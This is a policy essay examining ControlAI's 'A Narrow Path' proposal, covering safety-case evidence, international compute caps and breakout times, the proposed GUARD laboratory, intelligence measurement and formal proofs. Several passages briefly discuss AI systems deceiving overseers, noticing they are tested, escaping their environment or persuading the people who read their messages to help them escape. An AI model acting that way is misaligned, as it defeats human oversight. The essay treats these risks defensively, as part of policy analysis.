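By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The company deserves credit for raising the estimate publicly, but a regulator could not compare "low" with the numerical limits in other proposals.

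Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as able to help make known biological and chemical weapons, though not new ones. For known weapons, the company can therefore no longer claim that the model is unable to help, and has to rely on refusals and safeguards.

More paperwork will not necessarily help. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because developers are working faster and increasingly use AI to write their documents. They want the people who approve a model to show that they can explain the safety argument, predict what would follow from it and challenge it. They add that AI companies do not supply safety cases that their customers could build on. ControlAI's application licence would need something similar,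 since a start-up cannot examine the training of a model it rents.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Method | The model cannot | The model will not | Safeguards prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Partly, for specialised knowledge that nobody supplies again | No | No |
| Testing | Weakly, and better if testers first train the model on the task | For requests like those tested | For the attacks that testers tried |
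| Interpretability | No, though it can disprove the claim | Weakly, by revealing awareness of tests | By helping monitors notice misuse |
| Restricting access and monitoring | No | No | Yes, while the developer runs the model and the safeguards work |

A developer could make a fairly good case today that a modest language model lacks detailed knowledge of one dangerous field. It would filter that field out of the training data, then train the model on it to test how quickly the knowledge returns, and keep the model on its own servers without access to the relevant papers. Nobody has published a comparable case for one of the strongest general models across every capability of concern. Filtering does little to stop a model from breaking out of its environment or automating AI research, and the evidence that models can't do these things gets weaker as they get better at programming.

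If ControlAI's regulator accepted the claim that safeguards prevent misuse, it could license some general models as long as they stayed on their developers' servers, but it could not license a strong model that anyone can download. If it instead required that the model itself be incapable of dangerous tasks, it would have to refuse the strongest general models.

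## How would countries enforce the limits, and where could stronger systems be built?

A regulator that refuses to license the strongest general models will soon face the objection that other countries allow them. *A Narrow Path* addresses this objection in Phase 1. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti discussed four conditions for a stable international system: dangerous systems must not spread, countries need a workable supervisory body, governments need ways to check on each other, and members must gain something by joining.

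### Keeping dangerous systems from spreading

Miotti argues that each additional country or group with a dangerous system creates a new way for things to go wrong and makes it harder for the others to keep to their limits. Above some level of danger, developers could therefore no longer publish a model's parameters for anyone to download.

Docker objected that people might see such control over technology as authoritarian. Miotti replied that people are not allowed to build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and that early limits protect privacy, because if every house had a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments could keep people safe only by watching every house.

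Preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing the model once it exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted.

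### The International AI Safety Commission

The supervising body would be an International AI Safety Commission, which Miotti models on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation that inspects nuclear sites. The commission would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member has a licensing regime and enforces the Phase 0 conditions. Countries would also monitor each other.

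The plan would control computing power much as nuclear agreements control uranium. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

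Satellites can show that a building exists but not what its chips are computing. To find that out, Miotti would start with on-site inspectors and later add monitoring inside the chips, which could show whether a training run has a valid licence and how much computing power it uses. Barnett warns that such mechanisms are still at an early stage and would have to withstand attacks by states. If rivals do not trust these mechanisms, the last resort is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they have no power, which would also stop people from using existing models on those chips.

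Military data centres will probably be the hardest to inspect. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are a good precedent for what rivals can agree to, but data centre inspectors can't just count large objects, as missile inspectors could, because they also have to find out what identical machines are doing.

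Docker also pointed out that international law is weakly enforced. In reply, Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the widespread ban on human cloning. The convention is a poor example, since it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. The IAEA is a better example, but it also depends on governments to punish violations. In the 2026 essay, Miotti suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Barnett adds that military force might be necessary in extreme cases.

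Miotti wants countries to try cooperation first because forcing a nuclear power to stop could lead to nuclear war. That risk also makes threats of force against such a country hard to believe, so the commission would depend on catching violations early, while sanctions still have time to work.

### Data-centre caps and breakout time

To gain that time, Miotti and colleagues would cap the computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. The commission could then calculate the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to train a forbidden system once it started violating a limit. In the interview, Miotti called the cap "a pretty high limit" but gave no figure. The 10^17 FLOP/s in ControlAI's 2025 brief is a licensing threshold rather than a cap, so a data centre may exceed it with a licence.

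That figure still works as an example. At full capacity, a data centre of that size needs a little over three years to reach the brief's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% use, the time is

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about 8 years, which should be enough for even a slow inspectorate. To keep the breakout time above one year, the cap could be no higher than about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

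A stricter limit on training shortens the breakout time unless the cap falls too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty describes a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. The same data centre would exceed MIRI's limit in under ten months.

A violator could also spread one run across several data centres, each within the cap. Miotti replies that this is inefficient, because chips in one building exchange data much faster than chips connected over the internet. How much that helps depends on how much speed the violator loses:

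| Data centres of 10^17 FLOP/s, at 40% use | Time to 10^25 FLOP with no loss of speed | Time if slow connections halve the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 years | Does not apply |
| 10 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 100 | 29 days | 58 days |

A cap on each building therefore does little to limit a country that has many of them. The commission would need to know the country's total computing power and what its data centres are running. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled violator might hide the transfers. Meanwhile, AI companies keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

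Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the calculation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A violator with one data centre may then finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. If the run would take *B* years with today's methods and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a violator who waits *t* years finishes after

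*t* + *B* ÷ *g*^*t* years.

The best choice of *t* brings this down to

(1 + ln(*B* ln *g*)) ÷ ln *g*,

provided that *B* ln *g* is greater than 1. With *B* = 8 and *g* = 3, the violator waits about two years, trains for 11 months and finishes after 2.9 years instead of 8. With *g* = 60, it takes 1.1 years. Lowering the cap hardly helps. A cap 100 times lower raises *B* to 800 years, but at *g* = 3 it delays the violator by only about another four years.

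This calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate and that the violator can use the new methods. The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems should slow progress, but it leaves human researchers free to find better algorithms. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Miotti and colleagues tried hard to leave ordinary AI research alone. If Barnett is right, that would be hard to do while maintaining a 20-year limit.

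### GUARD, the joint laboratory

The other new institution is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD. Miotti compares it to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. GUARD would work under the kind of security governments use for national secrets, and could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. Once its results were "proven safe", member countries would receive them.

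GUARD would let scientists build stronger systems before any private developer could, and collect some evidence from using them in one guarded place. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 rested partly on that kind of evidence.

It could also offer a way to relax the limits eventually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear under what conditions countries should do so.

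#### Who decides, and by what test

Docker asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive GUARD's results, since many of them could be used for both good and harm. Miotti replied that GUARD could release research that is proven safe and "safe by design", and could share some of it only with member governments. He did not say who would judge the proof or what test a system would have to pass.

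The commission seems the best judge, because GUARD's scientists, like a company's, would have a stake in their results. But the commission's members would also be waiting for the benefits, so it should give the final decision to people who do not represent governments hoping to use the system.

The test is harder to settle. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as stating that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If "proven" means anything close to a proof, GUARD could release narrow tools but would have to withhold its general models, perhaps for many years. If it means good test results, a private developer could supply those too, and would reasonably ask why only GUARD may build the system.

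#### Does GUARD have to obey the bans?

The ban on superintelligence would have to cover GUARD. Miotti presents the laboratory as a way to stop countries from building superintelligence on their own, and describes its product as transformative AI that people can control. Miotti's reasons for banning self-improvement and breaking out also apply no matter who owns the laboratory.

It is less clear whether GUARD must follow the rule on bounded systems. The rule requires a justification before anyone runs a system, but Miotti described GUARD as developing systems and sharing them after they are proven safe. This order suggests that GUARD would be allowed to study a system that it cannot yet show to be bounded. The world's most capable unproven systems would then all be in one laboratory. If GUARD must follow the rule, its main privilege is using more computing power.

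Earlier proposals by Miotti and Bilge, who co-wrote the plan, took different approaches to this risk. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 that a Multinational AGI Consortium develop all models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge proposed a joint laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP and a ban on all models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Bilge's version has the advantage of capping even the joint laboratory, although a fixed limit would become outdated there as it does elsewhere.

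Another objection to exempting a joint laboratory is that countries limit training because nobody, including the laboratory, knows how to control the most capable systems. If exceeding the limit might be catastrophic, it might still be catastrophic when GUARD does it. The limit could be set low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, but then countries would want to exceed it for their own projects.

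This argument is strong but incomplete. GUARD would have no competitor to beat, so it could stop for a year when a test went badly, and its security would make theft less likely. But these advantages help much less if a system can deceive its overseers, which is the danger that *A Narrow Path* takes most seriously.

The problem Barnett raises about deletion makes matters worse. Even if GUARD never released a dangerous model, other countries could not confirm that no copy had left the laboratory, and anyone who stole a copy would have a breakout time of almost zero. Barnett thinks that if such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the machines that could run it as well as those that train new ones. GUARD could therefore create the situation that the data-centre caps are meant to prevent.

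A commenter on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and access to its models, to make the industry more likely to support it and to speed up the work. But shareholders would press GUARD to release models quickly, and its freedom from that pressure is one of the best arguments for having it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, says that most policy proposals on this scale are very general, and offers a draft treaty in plain English. Governments would need that level of detail on GUARD to judge it. ControlAI may no longer consider GUARD essential, since neither its 2025 brief nor Miotti's 2026 essay mentions a joint laboratory. The brief would let licensed private developers train models above 10^25 FLOP themselves.

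### Why countries might not join

Docker suggested that Nigeria's economy might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti argued that Nigeria should join because superintelligence threatens it as much as anyone, and because members would share in GUARD's discoveries. Neither reason is very persuasive for a single government. If other countries kept the agreement, Nigeria would be protected from superintelligence whether or not it joined. GUARD's benefits would arrive late, and the most valuable might be the hardest to share. Miotti's example, a more powerful AlphaFold for chemistry and biology, could help people design new pathogens.

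Access to chips would be a more immediate reward for joining. Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would build on existing export controls. If advanced chips were sold only to members, Nigeria could buy them as soon as it joined. This would do little to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and China would have less reason to join as its own factories improve.

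#### China

China is unlikely to have the politically independent regulator that *A Narrow Path* calls for, because the Communist Party has authority over regulators and can change their priorities. Chinese enforcement of AI rules has been selective and tended to come in campaigns. A regulator under pressure to help a national champion might first overlook an underreported training run, then a weak safety test, until a laboratory was working towards a forbidden system.

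Local governments in China could undermine the limits even if Beijing sincerely supported them. Local officials are promoted partly for bringing in growth and investment, and an AI laboratory or data centre provides both. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed when the central government bypassed local officials and sent its own inspection teams.

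The nuclear industry shows a way around both problems. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites in China even though the Chinese agencies it works with belong to Party-led ministries. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and open records rather than regulatory independence, which China will not grant. The commission could also send inspectors and equipment directly to data centres, and call this technical support so that local officials are less likely to take offence.

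None of this would stop a national government from changing its mind. China has a reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but that reason weakens as it learns to make its own. The United States already needs foreign approval less, and as the leader in AI it may see little advantage in a treaty that lets China catch up. So the United States may be as likely to defect as China. *A Narrow Path* does not address this until Phase 1, but a government deciding whether to restrain its companies in Phase 0 will want to know what its rivals will do.

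### How long enforcement will remain possible

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one. A refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies are reversible. Continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The spread of untracked chips falls in between.

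These judgements are a reason not to wait for a treaty before doing anything else. A government that rejects inspections this year can accept them later, but by then dangerous models may need so few chips that inspectors cannot find the chips. Barnett also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because researchers do not know how many untracked chips are too many and cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they train it.

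In the 2026 essay, Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor. The plan has to work for 20 years, so if monitoring fails after five, inspectors would be unable to check whether the rules are being followed for the remaining 15.

Some useful measures don't need a treaty. Barnett recommends that governments find out where existing chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips, so that most of the hardware stays in large data centres. Barnett also recommends that governments limit the spread of chip-making equipment and make developers report on their models' abilities. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little today. They would make it much easier for governments to halt AI development later, though the steps alone would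 not halt it.

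## What would a predictive science of AI have to achieve?

Regulators and treaty inspectors would have a much easier job if developers knew what a model would be able to do before training it. Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* aims to provide that knowledge through a science of intelligence, a way to measure intelligence, and AI engineering that is safe by design. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti added to this list a way to specify what a system may and may not do.

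The science would include a theory that predicts which abilities result from a given design, data and amount of computing power. It would also need units of measurement, so that two laboratories examining the same model get the same answer. A specification language would let developers state a limit precisely enough for a computer to check whether a design respects it. With safe-by-design methods, engineers would build that limit into the system from the start. A simple example is a network that can only answer "tumour" or "no tumour".

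Nobody has such a theory yet. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) writes that "we hardly understand" how AI works, and hopes that physics, neuroscience and AI research can together explain it. Janků, Reddel and colleagues put it more bluntly in their title, *We have no science of safe AI*.

### Finding the line and staying below it

Miotti's reasoning starts with a scale of intelligence. Researchers would use it to find the level at which a system could overpower people, then set a limit below that level by applying a safety factor, as engineers do for bridges. Developers could build anything below the limit, but they would have to predict where a planned model will fall on the scale, because measuring it after training may be too late.

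Miotti's precedent is temperature. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another long before they could measure the difference, and they learned to measure it by experimenting and drawing up scales. The history supports Miotti on one important point, which is that useful measurement came well before the theory. Anders Celsius proposed a scale based on the freezing and boiling points of water in 1742, but Lord Kelvin didn't propose one based on the theory of heat until 1848. Between those dates, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could agree at both fixed points but differ by several degrees halfway between them, and it was hard to say which was right.

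But anyone can safely boil water to calibrate a thermometer. The most important fixed point on a scale of intelligence is the level at which people lose control of AI, and nobody can safely find that level by building an AI that reaches it.

How far below that level developers must stay depends on how well they can predict. As an illustration, suppose that people lose control of any system above 100 points, and that predictions of a new model's score have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of *s* points. The highest score a developer may aim for is then

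100 − *z* × *s*,

where *z* is 2.33 if the chance of overshooting may be 1 in 100, and 4.26 if it may be 1 in 100,000. Developers who build 1,000 models need roughly the second figure to keep the chance that any of them overshoots to 1%.

| Standard deviation of the prediction error (illustrative) | Highest target for a single model | Highest target for each of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 95 | 91 |
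| 5 points | 88 | 79 |
| 10 points | 77 | 57 |
| 20 points | 53 | 15 |

Developers could use most of the safe range if errors were 2 points, but errors of 20 points would force them to stop at 15, where their models might be useless.

The table assumes that everyone knows the line is at 100. Suppose instead that the estimate of the line has a standard deviation of 12 points and the prediction of the model has a standard deviation of 5. The combined error is √(12² + 5²) = 13 points, so the highest target for a single model falls from 88 to 70. Even perfect predictions of the model would raise it only to 72. Raising it much further would require learning more precisely where the line is, which is also the most dangerous part for researchers to test.

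Real errors can also be much larger than a normal distribution suggests. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, when in fact it produced extra fuel. Doubling their estimate as a safety factor would still have left them 3 megatons short. Safety factors allow for errors of a familiar size, so they can easily fail when designers have left something out.

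### Why scaling laws do not predict particular abilities

Developers already make one kind of prediction very well. A typical scaling law has the form

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the average error when the model predicts the next word-piece, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *E*, *A* and *α* are constants that developers estimate from smaller runs. Miotti points out that such laws are empirical observations, without a theory behind them of the kind physics has.

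A theory would not solve the main difficulty, which is that *L* is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one word-piece in 100,000 comes from detailed instructions for growing pathogens. A weak model is as unsure of the next piece of these instructions as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options, and a stronger one as if it were choosing among 5. That is a big improvement in a dangerous subject, but it changes the average error by only

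ln(50 ÷ 5) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.00002,

which nobody would notice on the curve.

Steady progress can also produce an ability suddenly. If a task has 50 steps and the model must get every step right, its chance of success is the chance for one step raised to the 50th power. At 90% per step, the model succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. A developer who measured small models on each step could have predicted this jump. But that requires knowing in advance which task to worry about and what its steps are, and models sometimes find other ways to do a task.

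### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using essentially this average error to limit AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*, as a shared metric. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word-piece is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

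A week later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. Laboratories would need safeguards in place before each increase. Unlike ControlAI's bounds, these limits could rise well above human ability, but both approaches need a measure of AI ability that rivals accept.

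Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. It is easy to measure, it distinguishes between models that both get full marks on an exam, and scaling laws can predict it before a training run. A regulator who set a limit on perplexity could therefore predict fairly accurately which planned runs would cross it.

But a model can become more capable without its perplexity falling. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for results, such as a program that works, and the model can get much better at producing them without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. The speedup began around April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at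 length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but a limit on perplexity could easily have missed much of the speedup.

Cheating would also be easy. A developer under a limit wants a bad score, and it could train a model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its other skills alone. Laboratories would also have to agree on the test text and on a unit for measuring error, since models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Measuring error per character would easily solve the unit problem, but the incentive to score badly is harder to remove.

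Perplexity could still be useful as a warning, because an unusually low figure would be a good reason to examine a model closely. But ControlAI's regulator would need evidence other than a high figure before leaving a model alone.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and considers it a physical phenomenon like any other. A rock has roughly none, a flower slightly more and a mouse more still. Miotti wants a way to measure whether an AI system is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person.

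Research on people gives this idea some support. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental task tended to do well on others, and inferred that a general factor contributed to all of them. Psychologists now usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills such as arithmetic at the bottom. But these correlations come from comparing people, who have similar brains. A dog is better than ChatGPT at finding a buried bone and much worse at French, and there is no obvious way to add the two results together.

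When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, and a thermometer ranks all objects in that same order. But one AI system may be better at persuasion and another at chemistry, so their ranking depends on the task.

Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines the results of many tests into one number. By this index, the best models improve each year by about as much as OpenAI's models did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single number works reasonably well because successive general models have tended to improve at most things together. A developer could break this pattern by deliberately removing one field of knowledge from a model, and ControlAI's rules would encourage developers to do so.

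Lewis (2026) objects more basically, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis contrasts this with temperature, where one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. Every available measure captures something related to ability and could distort its true shape. Even the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours, does not show whether going from one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from eight to sixteen.

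If Lewis is right, Miotti's safety factor has a problem, because subtracting a margin makes sense only on a scale with equal units. A regulator who can only rank models could still forbid any model stronger than one people have already used safely. But the regulator could not tell how far that model is from the danger line, or whether the next model would cover a tenth of the distance or all of it.

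Another difficulty is that "intelligence" can mean either what a system can do now or how quickly it can learn. A 2019 report by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the two. A child learns quickly but cannot perform surgery, while AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well but learns nothing from its users. A regulator who measured only what a system can do now might approve a weak one that could learn to hack within a week.

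ControlAI may be able to use separate measures of hacking, persuasion and skill at AI research, each with its own limit, instead of a single scale. These would better match the rule on capabilities of concern. The regulator would then also have to consider combinations of abilities, since two moderate ones may be dangerous together.

### Predicting new tasks and new models

The best progress so far has come from using many scales. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate tasks as well as models. They wrote scoring guides, called rubrics, for the kinds of thinking and knowledge a task requires. A language model applies the rubrics to each question, which puts questions from quite different tests on the same scales.

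The researchers then run a new AI system on a collection of these rated questions. For each scale, they plot how the system's success changes as the questions become more demanding, which gives an ability profile. They can also train a simple program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the system will answer it correctly. The assessor's predictions were better than those of methods that didn't use the ratings, especially on new tasks and new tests.

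*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers of general systems can no longer hope to verify that every use will succeed. It also argues that average accuracy is no longer enough, because people need predictions for the particular question or order in front of them.

This is much closer to what ControlAI wants than a scaling law, but the predictions are not nearly certain enough to show that a system is bounded. As an illustration, suppose that a system's chance of solving a task is

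1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(2(*d* − *a*))),

where *a* is its ability and *d* the difficulty of the task, both on a scale from 0 to 5. A system with an ability of 3 solves 88% of tasks at level 2 and 12% at level 4. At level 5 it still solves nearly 2%, which is an excellent result for a teacher choosing homework and a terrible one for a regulator worried about weapons. For a chance of one in a million, the task would have to be about seven levels above the system's ability, and the scale has no room for that.

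The method also predicts how an existing system will do on new tasks, but researchers have to run the system first. To predict a model's performance before training it, a developer would have to forecast its whole profile from smaller models, and a change in the training method could make that forecast wrong.

A profile of abilities also leaves out what a system is inclined to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring these propensities too. A developer needs such measurements to support the claim that a model could help an attacker but will refuse.

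Testers have trouble keeping their measurements up to date even for models that already exist. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To measure beyond that range, testers need tasks that take people several days, and they need to find people to do them.

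Extending past trends is also unreliable. A forecast for April 2026 made two years earlier by extending the trend in Epoch AI's index would have been too low by nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

Predicting one model from its developer's plans may be easier than forecasting the whole field. But an error like this still matters for the safety margin, because everyone who relies on the same trend misses in the same direction, and averaging more forecasts does not remove a shared error. If predictions in the earlier illustration were typically 10 points too low, every target in the table would have to fall by another 10 points.

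### Must the theory come first?

Docker was sceptical that a grand theory would come before the product. Historically, people have usually tinkered, sold something somewhat unsafe, and improved it when it failed. Docker's example of the steam engine fits this pattern. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of such engines until 1824.

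Miotti agreed that people can build AI without a theory, as they do now, but argued that they need one to make it safe, because they may not get a second try. Miotti compared AI with the first atomic bombs, whose makers worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Without a theory of nuclear physics, they could not have calculated whether it would.

Miotti also argued that researchers don't have to choose between theory and tinkering. They can compare today's systems with people on real tasks, see exactly where the systems fail, and use the results to build better tests and eventually a theory. Miotti thinks too few people in machine learning work this way, though some research on the physical principles of deep learning is an exception.

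The reply succeeds if Miotti is right that one failure could be final. But the nuclear comparison also shows how much a theory can leave out. Miotti mentioned a bomb whose blast radius was several orders of magnitude larger than its makers expected. Castle Bravo, the best-known case, released 2.5 times the expected energy. Its blast radius was only about 36% larger than expected, because the radius grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. The miscalculation was smaller than Miotti remembered, but the physicists who made it had a far better theory than AI researchers have.

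Another problem is that a theory of which designs produce which abilities would help anyone who wanted to build superintelligence with less computing power. The theory of steam engines had this kind of effect. Carnot wanted to know how much work an engine could possibly do, and the theory that followed helped engineers build much more powerful ones. Ganguli hopes for a science that "explains and improves" how intelligence emerges, and it is hard to explain this without also helping people improve it.

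So Phase 2 research could shorten the breakout times on which Phase 1 depends. ControlAI could ask GUARD to keep the most useful results secret, but fewer scientists could then criticize the theory, so it would probably contain more mistakes. Starting with measurement would be safer because it reveals less about how to build a stronger system, although developers could also use a good measure to see which of their experiments are working.

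### What a formal proof can cover

For the highest level of confidence, Miotti looks to formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Suppose an insulin pump is specified to deliver at most 10 units in any 60 minutes. A proof that it meets this limit would cover every possible sequence of button presses, including ones no tester would think to try.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider testing alone insufficient when people need very high confidence in a system. The developer must also thoroughly understand the system's internal design and operation. Developers normally understand a pump this well, but it is not yet possible to understand a large neural network to that degree.

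Miotti said engineers already use formal methods for military helicopters and nuclear plants. The most famous example of these methods is probably seL4, the core of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C code correct. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Engineers later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter.

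In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues also proved properties of small neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One property, for example, was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will not advise that the way is clear. This was easy to specify because the network's inputs are distances, speeds and angles.

A general model's size makes it very hard to prove that the model will behave safely, but the bigger problem is that nobody can specify exactly what to prove. The model's inputs are sentences, and nobody knows how to write "does not help anyone make a biological weapon" as a formula about tokens, since the same sentence may help an attacker, a doctor or a novelist.

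Miotti accepts that developers need not prove everything. They could begin with core components and make assumptions, such as a certain amount of computing power and no internet access. Limited proofs of this kind seem the most promising use of proof for ControlAI's rules. A developer might prove that the software between a model and the outside world passes on only certain kinds of message, whatever the model does. That would be strong evidence that the model could not escape by sending other kinds, though it could still persuade the person who reads the messages to help it.

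#### Proofs written by AI

AI is making proofs easier to write. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, people only have to trust the checker, which is a fairly small program, and confirm that the statement at the top is the one they wanted proved. They don't have to trust the AI system or read every line, however long the proof is.

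A regulator could use the same arrangement for software. Developers' best excuse for not having a proof is that writing one takes a team several years, and that excuse no longer holds if AI can write it in a week.

In 2024 Miotti hoped that narrow systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof would do this work, because a system that only proves theorems is easy to bound. General models can write proofs too, but ControlAI's regulator might refuse to license them. A checked proof is safe to accept even if the model that wrote it was not safe to run, so the regulator would face an awkward choice about whether to use the best available tool to write the proofs it needs.

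Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem of specifying what to prove. Fermat's last theorem can be stated in one line, though it took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Before anyone can prove that an AI system is harmless, people have to agree on what "harmless" means and define it as exactly as the theorem is stated.

#### ARIA's change of course

Miotti's main example of progress on specifications was work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) describes Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop numerical safety guarantees by combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. The programme's goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI systems.

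For example, an AI system might propose a new schedule for an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would use a model of the grid to work out the consequences, compare them with a specification such as a maximum chance of a blackout, and let the schedule through only with a proof that it complies.

ARIA has since changed the programme because, according to its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, and aims to build a free toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. People cannot check software by hand as fast as AI can write it. In a test ARIA cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

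The new programme may well be more useful in the next few years, because software without security flaws would be harder for any AI system to break into. But it moves away from what Phase 2 needs most, a guarantee about how a powerful AI system will behave. ARIA's reason for the change is also a bad sign for a plan that depends on international agreement.

#### The model and the world

Even a perfect gatekeeper only proves claims about its model of the grid. If the model leaves out a faulty transformer, there may be a blackout even though the proof is valid.

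Verified software has the same limitation. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit the way modern processors guess what a program will do next. An attacker can use the traces of those guesses to steal data from a program that contains no ordinary error. Most earlier proofs about software did not cover such attacks, because they were based on a simpler model of the processor. Likewise, a flawless proof based on the assumptions of Castle Bravo's designers would still have given the wrong yield, 6 megatons.

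Engineers can correct such a model once they find the mistake, and writing a proof at least forces them to state their assumptions. It is much harder to prove things about an AI system that acts among people, because the model would have to include how people respond to what the system tells them. A very capable system might also discover where the model is wrong before its developers do. Proofs are therefore likely to be convincing for narrow systems, and for the barriers around a system, long before they are convincing for a general system.

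### When would the ban on superintelligence end?

ControlAI's summary of *A Narrow Path* sets a minimum of 20 years for the ban on superintelligence, but no end date. It names no discovery or vote that would lift the ban, and nobody builds superintelligence in any of the plan's phases.

Miotti came closer to stating a condition in the interview, saying that humanity should not develop superintelligence "until we know how to control it". This suggests that the ban could end once people know how, but Miotti did not say who would decide whether they do. Miotti also called the dream of superintelligence somewhat utopian, because more technology cannot resolve conflicts between what people want. For example, only one person can be the best at something, and some people want others to suffer. Someone who holds that view has less reason to plan for the end of the ban.

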